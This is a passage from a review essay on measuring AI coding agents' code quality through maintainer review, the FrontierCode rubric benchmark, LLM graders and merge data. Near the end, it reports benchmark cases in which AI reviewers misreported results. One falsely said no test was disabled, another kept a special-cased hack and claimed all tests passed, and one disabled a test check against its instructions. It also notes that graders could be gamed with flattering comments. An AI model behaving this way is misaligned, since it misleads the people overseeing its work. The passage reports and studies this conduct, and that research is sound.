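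The closest evidence on 2026 models comes from everyday use. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) examines pull requests written with Anthropic's Claude Code around six model upgrades. It also uses the sudden withdrawal of one model, Claude Fable 5, days after its release in June 2026. Fable 5 had scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. As the title indicates, the higher scores did not lead to more completed work. But the developers chose their own tasks and could revise the code, and switching models may also have changed speed and usage limits. The result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts METR's figures for unrevised patches.

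### How the conditions differed from ordinary review

In METR's study, a rejection meant that the maintainer requested changes, which in a real project is often a step toward a merge. The first version of Django's username fix would have counted as rejected under METR's rules. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. It thinks better instructions would probably solve many of the problems with quality and conventions.

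Other conditions favored the agents. The maintainers ignored missing tests, and METR had cleaned up the debugging files.

The lack of CI could have affected the verdicts either way. METR could not run the projects' automatic checks on such old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader. In a real pull request, a formatting check might have prompted the agent to tidy its code before anyone read it. But maintainers who could not run the tests may have missed faults. Knowing that the patches had passed may also have made them more lenient, as it did most of the AI reviewers in Hu and colleagues' experiment, though they still rejected most of the AI patches.

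The three projects are mature, with many users and detailed conventions. A small company may not need the same standard of documentation or style, and would probably accept more of the patches unchanged. METR also notes that open-source projects may change their standards as agents write and review more of the code.

### What the maintainers' verdicts add

All 312 patches in the main comparison had passed the tests, so the test results did not distinguish them. The maintainers accepted 68% of the golden patches and about 39% of the AI patches, a much larger difference than random verdicts would produce. Some maintainers may have recognized golden patches, which could account for part of the difference, but recognition does not explain their specific complaints about bugs in the AI patches.

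The study provides less evidence that the rejected patches were worse in the long run. Nobody deployed them, so nobody could count later failures or the hours other programmers spent working around them. If a maintainer rejected a patch for faulty behavior, researchers could write a test that exposes the fault. Rejections based on readability are harder to check, because the extra work would appear only when someone next had to change the code.

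The study also provides no direct evidence of how well review resists gaming, because none of these models were trained against the four maintainers' verdicts. It compares passing tests, which developers had probably already optimized against, with maintainer review, which they had not. The maintainers' verdicts are comparable to those of the invented reviewers in the worked example before training, when those reviewers accepted few bad patches.

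A model trained on maintainers' verdicts might learn to reuse existing functions and follow a project's conventions, which would improve its code. It might also learn to write clean, plausible code that omits a case reviewers tend to overlook. METR's data cannot show which effect would dominate, and its 343 maintainer verdicts are far too few to train a model and find out.

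## Benchmarks built from maintainers' criteria

METR's reviewers had to read every patch they judged, so testing a new model that way requires new reviews. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, asked maintainers to write down in advance what a good solution to each task must do. A program can then apply those criteria to any number of patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the resulting benchmark in June, and a harder version, FrontierCode 2.0, followed in October.

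### How FrontierCode grades a patch

The first version has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers helped build them, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent receives a description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the project's guidelines on tests, formatting and style. It has to work out the rest from the repository, as a human contributor would.

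For each task, the maintainer writes a rubric, a list of criteria for grading the change. Each criterion uses one of six methods:

| Method | What the grading program does | When the patch passes |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Runs hidden tests on the patched code | All tests pass |
| Command | Runs a command, such as the project's build or formatting check | The command reports no error |
| Reverse-classical | Runs the agent's own tests on the original code | The tests fail |
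| Adaptive classical | Has a language model adjust the tests or the code so that they fit together, then runs the tests | The adjusted tests pass |
| Scope | Checks which files changed, how much, and sometimes where within a file | The change stays within the limits |
| Prompt | Has a language model compare the diff with a written criterion | The model's score reaches a threshold |

Django asks its reviewers to confirm that a new test fails without the fix, and the reverse-classical method automates this check. It catches tests that would pass no matter what the code did. But a test that checks very little can still meet the criterion if it fails on the old code for a trivial reason, such as calling a function that did not exist yet.

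Adaptive grading addresses problems like the unmentioned function name in the Pylint task, since a language model could change the name in the tests to match the patch. But the tool may also edit the application code, so a careless edit could fix a bug that the tests should have exposed.

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker, which would stop a merge, or a non-blocker, which would not necessarily stop one. Blockers can concern speed or scope as well as correctness. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Here is an invented rubric with two patches:

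| Criterion | Kind | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests pass | Blocker | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Only relevant files change | Blocker | 20 | Yes | No |
| The agent's tests fail on the old code | Non-blocker | 15 | No | Yes |
| Names are clear | Non-blocker | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| The code reuses an existing function | Non-blocker | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | | **85%** | **0%** |

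Patch B meets criteria worth 80 points but scores zero because it edits files it should have left alone. An agent that wrote patch A in two of five runs and patch B in the other three would have an average score of 34% and a pass rate of 40%.

Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to pass it with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and checks that a valid but unusual solution passes. Cognition also has Devin look for ways to exploit the rubric. The author then writes four solutions meant to earn different scores, and a Cognition researcher reviews every task.

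### A patch that works and still fails

One of the tasks that Lu and colleagues published comes from jsonschema, a project written in C++. The agent must write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and prints it to standard error, the output stream that programs use for errors and warnings. It must then use the function for every warning in the program. Some warnings are several lines long, and there are two ways to print them (simplified):

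```cpp
// What the maintainer requires
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";

// What Claude Opus 4.8 wrote
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text to the same place, so a test of the program's output cannot distinguish them. But the second works properly only if `LOG_WARNING()` writes to `std::cerr`, the C++ name for standard error. If someone later redirected the function to a file, the first line of each warning would go there and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer made the first version a blocking requirement. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second, which scores zero.

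A zero seems harsh for this mistake. The description tells the agent to use the function for every warning but does not mention warnings with several lines. FrontierCode, like METR's experiment, grades first drafts, and the agent could probably correct this one within minutes. Still, the requirement is fairer than the hidden function name in the Pylint task, because a programmer can infer it from the purpose of `LOG_WARNING()`.

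### Scores from June to October 2026

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the 50 hardest tasks, with 13.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Opus 4.8 also led on the 100 hardest tasks, a set called Main, with 34.3%, and on all 150, with 51.8%.

Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every reasoning setting and reported the setting with the best average. This choice raises scores a little, and probably more for models with many settings. Having only 50 tasks is a larger source of uncertainty, because the standard error of a 13.4% average could be nearly 5 points. The lead on the hardest set alone would therefore be weak evidence that Opus 4.8 was better.

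Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares eight newer models on versions 1.1 and 2.0. The last column shows how far each model's score fell, as a share of its version 1.1 score.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 20% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 52% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 40% |
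| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 45% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 56% |

The version 1.1 scores cover the 100 Main tasks, so the June figure most comparable to Opus 5.5's 54.6% is 34.3%, not 13.4%. The comparison is still loose because the rules changed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a run now scores zero if the agent consulted an online source containing the solution.

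A model tuned to version 1.1 would probably do worse on new tasks. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, dropped from third to sixth place among the eight models a month after *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised its 50.0% in September. But Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and Kimi K3's score fell slightly more. SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 grew from 5.8 points on version 1.1 to 6.2 points on version 2.0. If the extra training had mostly taught SWE-2 the peculiarities of version 1.1, that lead should have shrunk. The training may still have favored habits that both versions reward, since Cognition produced both versions with largely the same methods.

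Harder tasks may explain much of the unevenness. Reference solutions in version 2.0 change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, a task may describe a bug in one part of the code, and the agent must also find and fix the same bug in a related part.

Cognition also evaluated SWE-2 on Terminal-Bench and found a similar split. On version 2.1, SWE-2 scored 92.8% and GPT-6 Astra 89.9%. On Terminal-Bench 4, where all the models scored much lower, SWE-2 fell to 27.3% and GPT-6 Astra to 57.9%. Models with similar scores on easier tasks can therefore differ widely on harder ones, although developers may have tuned their models to the older Terminal-Bench too.

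FrontierCode 2.0 also has 43% more blockers, and adding blockers hurts weaker models more. Suppose a task goes from 7 blockers to 10, and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. If the scores were simple pass rates, the added blockers would change them as follows:

```
Claude Opus 5.5:  0.546^(10/7) ≈ 0.42
Kimi K3:          0.442^(10/7) ≈ 0.31
```

Opus 5.5 scored a little higher than this, at 45.5%, and Kimi K3 much lower, at 17.7%. The number of blockers therefore probably explains only a small part of the difference between them. Cognition changed the tasks, their size and the criteria all at once, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the rest came from fitting. New tasks as difficult as the old ones, with equally strict rubrics, would test that more directly.

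### How much the benchmark proves

Cognition profits if its own products do well on the benchmark, though it published SWE-2's large drop. It keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them and agents cannot look up the answers, but outsiders therefore cannot check whether a blocker is reasonable or a rubric has gaps. Epoch AI also lists FrontierCode results, but it takes them from Cognition's leaderboard, so they are not an independent check.

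In its launch announcement, Cognition describes FrontierCode's main accuracy figure in two ways. It first claims a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, and later 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks". These claims differ because misclassifications also include false negatives. If a benchmark misjudged 40 patches, half of them false positives and half false negatives, removing 81% of the false positives would leave about 24 errors, a reduction of only 40%. Cognition also decided for itself which patches each benchmark had misjudged.

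Lu and colleagues go further and state that maintainers would approve any pull request that satisfies the criteria. They support this by describing how closely maintainers worked on the rubrics, but unlike METR, they do not report having maintainers review passing patches. METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the golden patches, so one maintainer's rubric may not predict even a close colleague's verdict.

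FrontierCode does not treat a past merge as proof of quality. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. Cognition found that merged changes often mishandled unusual cases, and an AI agent auditing one of them discovered a security vulnerability. Some differences may have other causes, such as a change in the task's scope, so 80% is not an estimate of how often maintainers merge faulty code.

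The benchmark therefore applies a stricter standard than merge decisions do. A rubric that took many hours to write and test is closer to Wen and colleagues' ideal of expert judgment without time limits than to a quick merge decision. The rubric is also less flexible than a maintainer, because the grading program can apply only the criteria it contains.

### Where LLM graders agree with people

Several of FrontierCode's methods depend on a language model, and the launch announcement does not report how often that model agrees with the maintainers. Research on other LLM graders suggests that agreement is highest on narrow questions.

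*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to decide whether one pull request directly fixed a problem in an earlier one. For agents' pull requests, the model and a human agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two humans labeling a different sample agreed at about the same level (0.77). When the model reported a direct fix, it was right 90% of the time.

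LLM graders did worse on broader questions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared their verdicts on 200 cases of agent behavior with the majority view of three people who labeled each case. The graders agreed strongly with people on questions about file reading, the state of the agent's environment and its use of resources. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking all its actions through a long log and assessing their combined result. Similarly, in *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026), a language model agreed moderately with people on how specific a developer's prompt was, but less on what the prompt conveyed about verification.

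These results support FrontierCode's approach of asking several narrow questions instead of one broad question about whether to merge, but they do not show that a language model can answer the questions about design and readability as a maintainer would.

An LLM grader can also miss faults that a simple program would catch. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) studied cases in which two changes to the same code clash and someone must combine them. The researchers first tested their grader on 292 solutions that people had labeled, and it accepted none of the bad solutions but only 64.6% of the good ones. When grading solutions written by language models, it then accepted four of the five that failed an automatic check of the code's structure. Cognition prefers ordinary tests wherever a program can reliably check a requirement, which should prevent many errors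 of this kind.

### What sways an LLM grader

Superficial features of code can change an LLM grader's verdict. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested graders on code in five programming languages. Longer variable names, comments praising the code and appeals to authority usually made the graders more favorable. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. The study predates the models in FrontierCode's 2026 results, so newer graders may do better.

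*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested graders that chose the better of two pieces of code, varying the instructions around the code but not the code itself. On a test-writing task, one GPT-based grader's accuracy fell from 77.46% to 62.51% when the prompt contained a distraction. Some other cues improved accuracy when they favored the right answer and reduced it when they favored the wrong one.

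Agents normally cannot edit a grader's instructions, but they choose the names and comments in their patches. If a grader biased by these were used as a training reward, the model could learn to write flattering comments because they consistently raise the score. FrontierCode limits this problem with tests and other blockers, since comments cannot make up for failing one. Among patches that meet every blocker, a biased grader could still reward the wrong habits.

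Graders of code can also become less reliable as agents improve, like the grader that Gupta and Joshi cite. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had LLM graders judge patches that 35 agent configurations wrote for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then compared their verdicts with the test results. The graders accepted failed patches more often when a more capable agent had written them. A follow-up on the same tasks with eight configurations of another agent system found the same pattern, and Youden's J, the gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad patches, fell as capability rose.

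Li's labels came from tests, and human review of the patches was still pending. Some of SWE-bench Verified's tests reject valid solutions, and a more capable agent may write more of these solutions. Some of the grader's apparent false acceptances may therefore be correct, and the true increase in false acceptances could be smaller than measured.

The results still matter for anyone who calibrates a grader once and keeps using it. When Li corrected the graders' verdicts on a new agent using error rates measured on the previous version, the average error in comparing the two rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Retesting a grader on the old patches would not reveal this problem, because the error depends on the new agent's patches. Those patches need new labels, and the graders did little to reduce the number required. With 80 labeled tasks, adding the graders' verdicts narrowed the margin of error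 by only 5%.

Li randomized whether graders saw the agent's closing message about its work, to test whether it would sway them. The message had no detectable effect on how often they accepted failed patches.

### When a model makes the merge decision

An AI reviewer that can open files and run tests can learn more than a grader that reads only a diff, but only if it uses that access. In a benchmark published in November, *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) put models in small teams where a scripted colleague caused a problem. In one task, the model had to decide whether to merge a colleague's code.

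The code failed one of 13 tests. The colleague then added a file that removed the failing test from the run, so the test suite reported 12 passes and no failures. The colleague described the file as diagnostics and told OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that the file needed no review. The model read a log that recorded the earlier failure, the new file and the clean run, but it never opened the file. It told the team that no test had been disabled and agreed to merge.

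GPT-6 Astra opened the file, found that only 12 of the 13 tests had run, and refused to merge. It still refused to merge when the colleague asked it to leave the missing test out of its report. The two models differed in other cases too. Across all the benchmark's tasks about reporting misconduct, gpt-oss-120b scored 38%, while five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored 100%.

Stronger models sometimes broke rules they considered harmless to break. In another task, a test contradicted the specification, so correct code could not pass it. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to disable the whole test but approved a change that switched off only the faulty check. The model's instructions forbade any change to the tests, so Wu and colleagues counted this as a failure. A human maintainer might well have approved the same change, which would not have harmed any users.

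Models were less reliable when they inherited another model's work. Wu and colleagues had models take over tasks in which a weaker model had already cheated or written a false record. The five leading models passed 81% of these tasks, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In one coding task, Kimi K3 had satisfied a faulty test by adding a line that returned a wrong answer for a single input. Claude Opus 5.5 recognized that the test was wrong, but kept the line and reported that all tests passed. GPT-6 Astra deleted the line and let the test fail.

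A small follow-up gave the new model a diff of the earlier model's changes. The earlier model's test edits then survived in 1 of 18 runs, compared with 17 without the diff. Special-cased code survived in 16 of 24 runs, compared with 22 without the diff. The diff therefore increased the restoration of altered tests far more than the removal of special cases, although both were visible in it.

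## What happens to agents' pull requests in real projects

Developers already use coding agents to open pull requests in real projects, where people merge or close them as part of their ordinary work. There are far more of these decisions than verdicts METR paid for, and a company could collect them cheaply. But they depend on who opened the pull request, how people on the project treat agents, and whether anyone read the code, as well as the quality of the code.

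Most of the evidence comes from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests written by coding agents (agent PRs) in 116,211 GitHub repositories up to August 1, 2025. The agents are OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The dataset also includes comments, reviews and code changes for 33,596 of the agent PRs, all from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars.

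Nearly all the studies below use this smaller part, a selection from it, or a later version. Studies that report the same pattern have often analyzed the same pull requests in different ways, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The results also describe the agents of 2025, which were much weaker than those of late 2026.

### Merge rates by agent and task

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid et al., 2026) found that projects had merged 71.5% of the 33,596 agent PRs. Codex wrote 65% of these PRs and had the highest merge rate. Projects merged 51% of the other agents' PRs.

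Merge rates also depended on the task. Projects merged 84% of documentation changes and 79% of changes to CI settings, but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. An agent that mostly edits documentation can therefore have a higher merge rate than a better agent that mostly fixes bugs.

The table compares these rates with those from two other samples. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers closed pull requests from AIDev's Python projects up to November 2025. Qi and colleagues studied only performance fixes.

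| Agent | All tasks, including open PRs (Ehsani and colleagues) | Closed PRs in Python projects (Mazloomzadeh and colleagues) | Closed performance fixes (Qi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 90% | 73% |
| Cursor | 65% | 54% | 42% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 76% | 73% |
| Devin | 54% | 38% | 30% |
| Copilot | 43% | 69% | 50% |

Codex ranks first or ties for first in every sample, but the order of the other agents varies. Copilot is last in one sample and ahead of both Cursor and Devin in the other two.

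Part of the difference comes from pull requests that are still undecided. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) examined 8,106 bug-fix pull requests from AIDev. Projects had merged 42.4% of Copilot's and 42.9% of Devin's, but 21.8% of Copilot's were still open, compared with 3.0% of Devin's. Among closed pull requests, the merge rate was 54% for Copilot and 44% for Devin.

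Even a consistent ranking by merge rate would not show which agent writes the best code, because the agents are used on different projects with different standards. Users can also discard an agent's bad attempts before they become pull requests. This keeps those attempts out of the dataset and could raise the agent's merge rate even if its code is no better. Discarding attempts is easiest when the user opens the pull request, as is normal with Codex.

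### Who merges agent PRs

Codex, Cursor and Claude Code normally open pull requests from their operator's account, and the operator usually merges them too. In Qi and colleagues' data, operators made 81% of the merges for Codex, 95% for Cursor and 84% for Claude Code. Copilot and Devin use bot accounts, so someone else has to merge their work.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) found that 77.5% of the merged agent pull requests (PRs) in AIDev were merged by their own submitters, compared with 57.6% of the merged human PRs. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code supplied about 80% of the merged agent PRs, so the high rate of self-merging probably reflects how these products open PRs.

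An operator who merges an agent's change may have read it carefully and probably knows what it was meant to do. But the operator also asked for the change, so the merge is not an independent judgment. Operators also often merge quickly. Qi and colleagues counted 306 performance fixes that operators had merged themselves. Operators merged 209 of these within an hour, and 97% of those 209 have no written comment from a person.

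For example, Codex wrote a 19-line change to wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio. The change was supposed to store a sound's frequency data so that zooming would not require recalculating it. The project's owner merged it after four minutes, but the new code checks a stored value that it never sets, so the program still recalculates the data every time for decoded audio.

Qi and colleagues collected 1,059 agent PRs and 953 human PRs from five repositories to compare agents and people under the same maintainers. Almost all the agent PRs came from Devin.

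| | Agent PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by someone other than the author | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, among those approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, among those not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |
| Merged by someone other than the author | 39% | 35% |

People's pull requests were merged about twice as often as agents' overall, but much of that gap came from people merging their own unapproved work. Merges by someone other than the author were about equally common for both groups. People's pull requests were approved more often, which could reflect better code, more trust or both.

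Two pull requests to crewAI, a tool for building AI agents, separate these explanations in one case. Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some results. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days without activity. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved that pull request within seven minutes, and its author merged it seven minutes later. The code was the same, so its quality cannot explain the different outcomes, though the right person may have been available the second time.

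*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, but their technical reasons for stopping a review were largely the same for both. These answers are self-reported and may differ from how respondents actually review.

### How much review comes before a merge

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) found that 61.4% of the 33,596 agent PRs had no review. Another 23% (7,625) were reviewed only by AI tools, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

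These figures probably understate human review. Duma and colleagues analyzed 39,122 review comments, which is exactly the number of general discussion comments in AIDev. The dataset stores approvals and comments on individual lines of code separately, so a maintainer who read and approved a change without writing in the discussion may count as not having reviewed it.

Human pull requests also often go unreviewed. In repositories where the data include both kinds of pull request, 28.9% of agent PRs and 34.5% of human PRs had no review. People took part in reviewing about 30% of each. The high overall share of agent PRs without review comes mainly from the other repositories, where about three quarters had none.

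In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, 26% of people's comments on agent PRs gave instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on human PRs. Duma and colleagues classed most of the rest as ordinary review comments, a category that also includes short messages such as "thanks". Automated review may have overtaken human review in repositories that adopt agents, according to a finding by He and colleagues cited in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026).

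Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, looked for signs that reviewers had influenced the code. They started with 11,048 closed agent PRs from repositories with at least 500 stars and removed 1,249 that they classed as reviewed only by bots. They describe the remaining 9,799 as human-reviewed, but this set seems to include PRs that nobody commented on, because it still contains 2,834 merged Codex PRs, the same number that *Who Finishes the Job?* lists without such a filter.

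Peralta and colleagues then read 717 of the 9,799 pull requests, including 364 that projects had merged. Of the merged ones, 56 (15.4%) showed visible intervention by reviewers. In half of these, the agent revised its code after feedback, and in the other half a reviewer made changes directly. The changes mostly concerned missing tests, CI settings or project conventions. Another 288 (79.1%) showed no sign of feedback or reviewers' edits, and the remaining 20 were unclear.

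The share of merged PRs in which reviewers intervened varied widely by agent. It was 29 of 49 for Copilot but only 1 of 167 for Codex. Reviewers therefore more often deserved part of the credit for a merged Copilot PR, while merged Codex PRs usually showed no sign that anyone had questioned the code.

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that having at least one review was the factor most strongly associated with merging. But Yoshioka and colleagues found that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.8% lower odds of a merge for agent PRs, and 2.7% higher odds for human PRs. Both results make sense if reviewers choose to look at promising changes and then comment most on those with problems.

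### Why projects close agent PRs

Three groups of researchers read samples of unmerged agent PRs and recorded the main reason each was not merged. Faults in the code, including failed tests and builds, were the main reason for 24% of the 562 PRs that Ehsani and colleagues could still access and 39% of the 326 bug fixes that Alam and colleagues read. Peralta and colleagues found clear failures by the agent in 36% of 353 PRs. In the older study of 350 human PRs, the comparable share was 14%, though the categories differ.

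Many of the other agent PRs had become unnecessary because another pull request had already solved the problem or contained the same work. This was true of 25% of Ehsani and colleagues' cases and 22% of Alam and colleagues' cases. Ehsani and colleagues found no meaningful human response in a further 41% of their sample.

Some closures do not involve a human decision. Devin closes its own pull requests after a week without activity. At the scheduling service Cal.com, it closed one pull request a second after announcing that the pull request was inactive, and no person had commented on it. Training a model on raw closures would count these automatic closures as maintainers' judgments.

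### Checking whether performance fixes worked

Merge rates and comments do not show whether merged code does what its author claims. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi and colleagues tested such claims for performance fixes, which are meant to make software run faster or use less memory. These fixes are a useful test case because researchers can measure the code's speed and memory use before and after the change.

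The researchers started with 71,677 agent PRs from a later version of AIDev, which also covers Google's agent Jules and runs to October 2025. A text filter selected 7,660 candidates, language models reduced these to 1,613, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 1,262 were fixes, spread across 582 repositories. Projects had closed 1,105 of these, merging 57% and refusing the other 480. Projects gave no reason for 61% of the refusals, and reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3%.

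Acceptance depended strongly on the repository's earlier experience with agents:

| History before the fix | Share of fixes merged |
|---|---|
| The repository had no earlier PRs from this agent | 37% |
| It had some but had merged none | 31% |
| It had merged 1 to 4 | 51% |
| It had merged 5 to 19 | 58% |
| It had merged 20 or more | 70% |

How often a repository had merged agents' earlier PRs mattered even more. Projects that had merged at most 40% of them accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Earlier research found that reputation also influences decisions about human pull requests. For agents, though, a long record of merges may mean only that one operator keeps merging their own agent's work.

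Changing tests made no detectable difference to whether projects merged a fix. They merged 55% of the fixes that changed tests and 58% of those that did not. The tests were often uninformative, which could explain this. One test, for the build tool Rsbuild, allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that took about 0.04 milliseconds before the fix, so it would have passed without any improvement.

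The code did matter in some ways. Merged fixes replaced or removed more existing code, with deletions making up 26% of their changed lines, compared with 15% in refused fixes. This difference also appeared among fixes by the same agent or in the same repository. It was clear in repositories that merged some agent PRs and refused others, but not in those that refused most of them. Decisions in a project that refuses nearly all agent PRs are therefore weak evidence about the code.

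The researchers also gave an AI judge 40 pairs of fixes, each containing one merged and one refused fix by the same agent in the same repository. The judge could not see the outcomes and preferred the merged fix in 33 pairs, so the code and descriptions contained more information about the decision than the measured features captured. This result may overstate the judge's ability, because some merged fixes had already been improved during review and the judge's training data may have included the public pull requests.

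Qi and colleagues then ran samples of merged and refused fixes, using different methods for each:

| | Merged fixes | Refused fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 30 that changed a test and were practical to build and measure | 30 drawn from those that reported a measurement, of which 23 could run |
| Measurement | 12 runs of each version at three workload sizes | 3 runs of each version on one workload |
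| Standard for success | At least 5% better, statistically reliable, and in line with any number claimed | At least half the claimed improvement, or 1.2 times as fast if no number was given |
| Met the standard | 18 | 6 |
| Improved, but by too little | 3 | 4 |
| No reliable gain, or worse | 9 | 13 |

The difference between 18 of 30 and 6 of 23 does not show that maintainers can recognize fixes that work, because the researchers selected the two samples differently and applied different standards to them. For 16 of the 23 refused fixes, the AI agent that ran the measurements also had to invent the workload, which may not have matched the situation the fix was meant for.

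Nine of the 30 merged fixes showed no reliable gain or made performance worse. This share can't be generalized to all merged performance fixes, because the researchers chose small, self-contained changes whose gains can easily disappear. Even if the 30 had been a random sample, 18 successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

More seriously, 14 of the 30 changed the program's behavior in ways their descriptions did not mention. The researchers found these changes by generating extra tests and running them on the old and new versions. In ten cases, the new version failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was supposed to handle. A new search method in the Java library java-util was 4.8 times faster with 600 entries, but it could not find entries that had been added in descending order. The project later fixed this. In another project,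 a limit on how often clients could send requests stopped working properly once more than 1,024 clients were active.

None of the fixes' own tests covered these inputs. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, they also passed on that code, so passing them was not evidence that the fix had achieved anything. In this sample, the merge decision and the tests often missed the same faults, so their errors were not independent.

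### What happens after the merge

*Who Finishes the Job?* followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 merged human ones to see how often they needed repairs. It counted a repair if a later pull request changed one of the same files, was merged within 30 days and directly fixed the earlier change. The odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones in the same repositories (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

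That estimate uses only the 2,012 agent PRs and 4,063 human ones that the researchers could follow for 30 days within the same period. Of these, 3.7% of the agent PRs and 2.3% of the human ones needed a repair, a small absolute difference. The count leaves out repairs made without a pull request. If people more often repair their own work that way, the true difference is smaller.

When an agent's work needed a repair, the same agent wrote it about 70% of the time, and a person wrote it 27% of the time. Within a repository, a pull request with ten times as many commits (saved sets of changes) had 6.1 times the odds of a later repair. Pull requests with more review activity also needed more repairs. Extensive review before a merge can therefore indicate a difficult change, and it does not guarantee that reviewers found all the problems.

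*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) provides the most independent check, because it uses a different dataset, Agents in the Wild. It followed individual lines of code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Later commits changed or removed agents' lines about as often as people's, but more of the changes to agents' lines were bug fixes. After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. A security scanner also found 14% more warnings per line in agents' code than in people's. The rate of serious warnings was 51% higher.

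Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are weaker evidence. Xia and Miller estimated a 42% higher revert rate for agents' lines, but the confidence interval runs from 43% lower to 254% higher. Nachuma and Zibran chose not to measure quality by reverts, because developers also undo changes when they redesign or reorganize code.

Agents' lines needed more upkeep relative to people's in projects that merged more pull requests without review. This relative upkeep was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of pull requests merged without review. Review may catch problems, but projects that skip it may also be careless in other ways. Together, the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

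Some evidence is more favorable to agents. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent PRs with the same number of human ones in Python projects and looked for commits that introduced bugs. Agents did about as well as people or better, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The study's choice of language, projects or measure could explain why its results conflict with those of other studies. Xia and Miller point out that some code they counted as human was probably written with unmarked AI help, which would make the two groups look more alike.

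### Making merge labels more informative

A raw merge label records that someone with the necessary permission added a change to a project. That person may have been the agent's operator, may not have read the code, and may have repaired it first. A company that wants to learn about code quality from these labels could filter them in several ways:

| Filter | What it removes | Remaining problem |
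|---|---|---|
| Require approval by a person other than the author or operator | Self-merges without independent approval and changes reviewed only by AI | The approver may have barely looked |
| Keep only refusals that state a fault in the code | Duplicates, inactivity and changed plans | Most refusals have no usable reason |
| Separate the agent's code from reviewers' edits | Credit for work that people did | Feedback may still have guided the agent |
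| Compare merged and refused changes within one repository | Differences between projects' habits | Few repositories have enough of both |
| Check for repairs after the merge | Changes whose faults surfaced quickly | Some faults stay unnoticed for months |

Independent approval is probably the most useful filter, because people other than the submitter merged only about 5,400 of the 24,014 merged agent PRs in AIDev. A comment from a maintainer's account does not show that a human reviewed the PR. In crewAI, 220 of 283 agent PRs had a comment from such an account that was labeled at the start as a review written by a crew of AI agents. A formal approval is better evidence, but only 28% of the merged performance fixes had one from someone other than the author.

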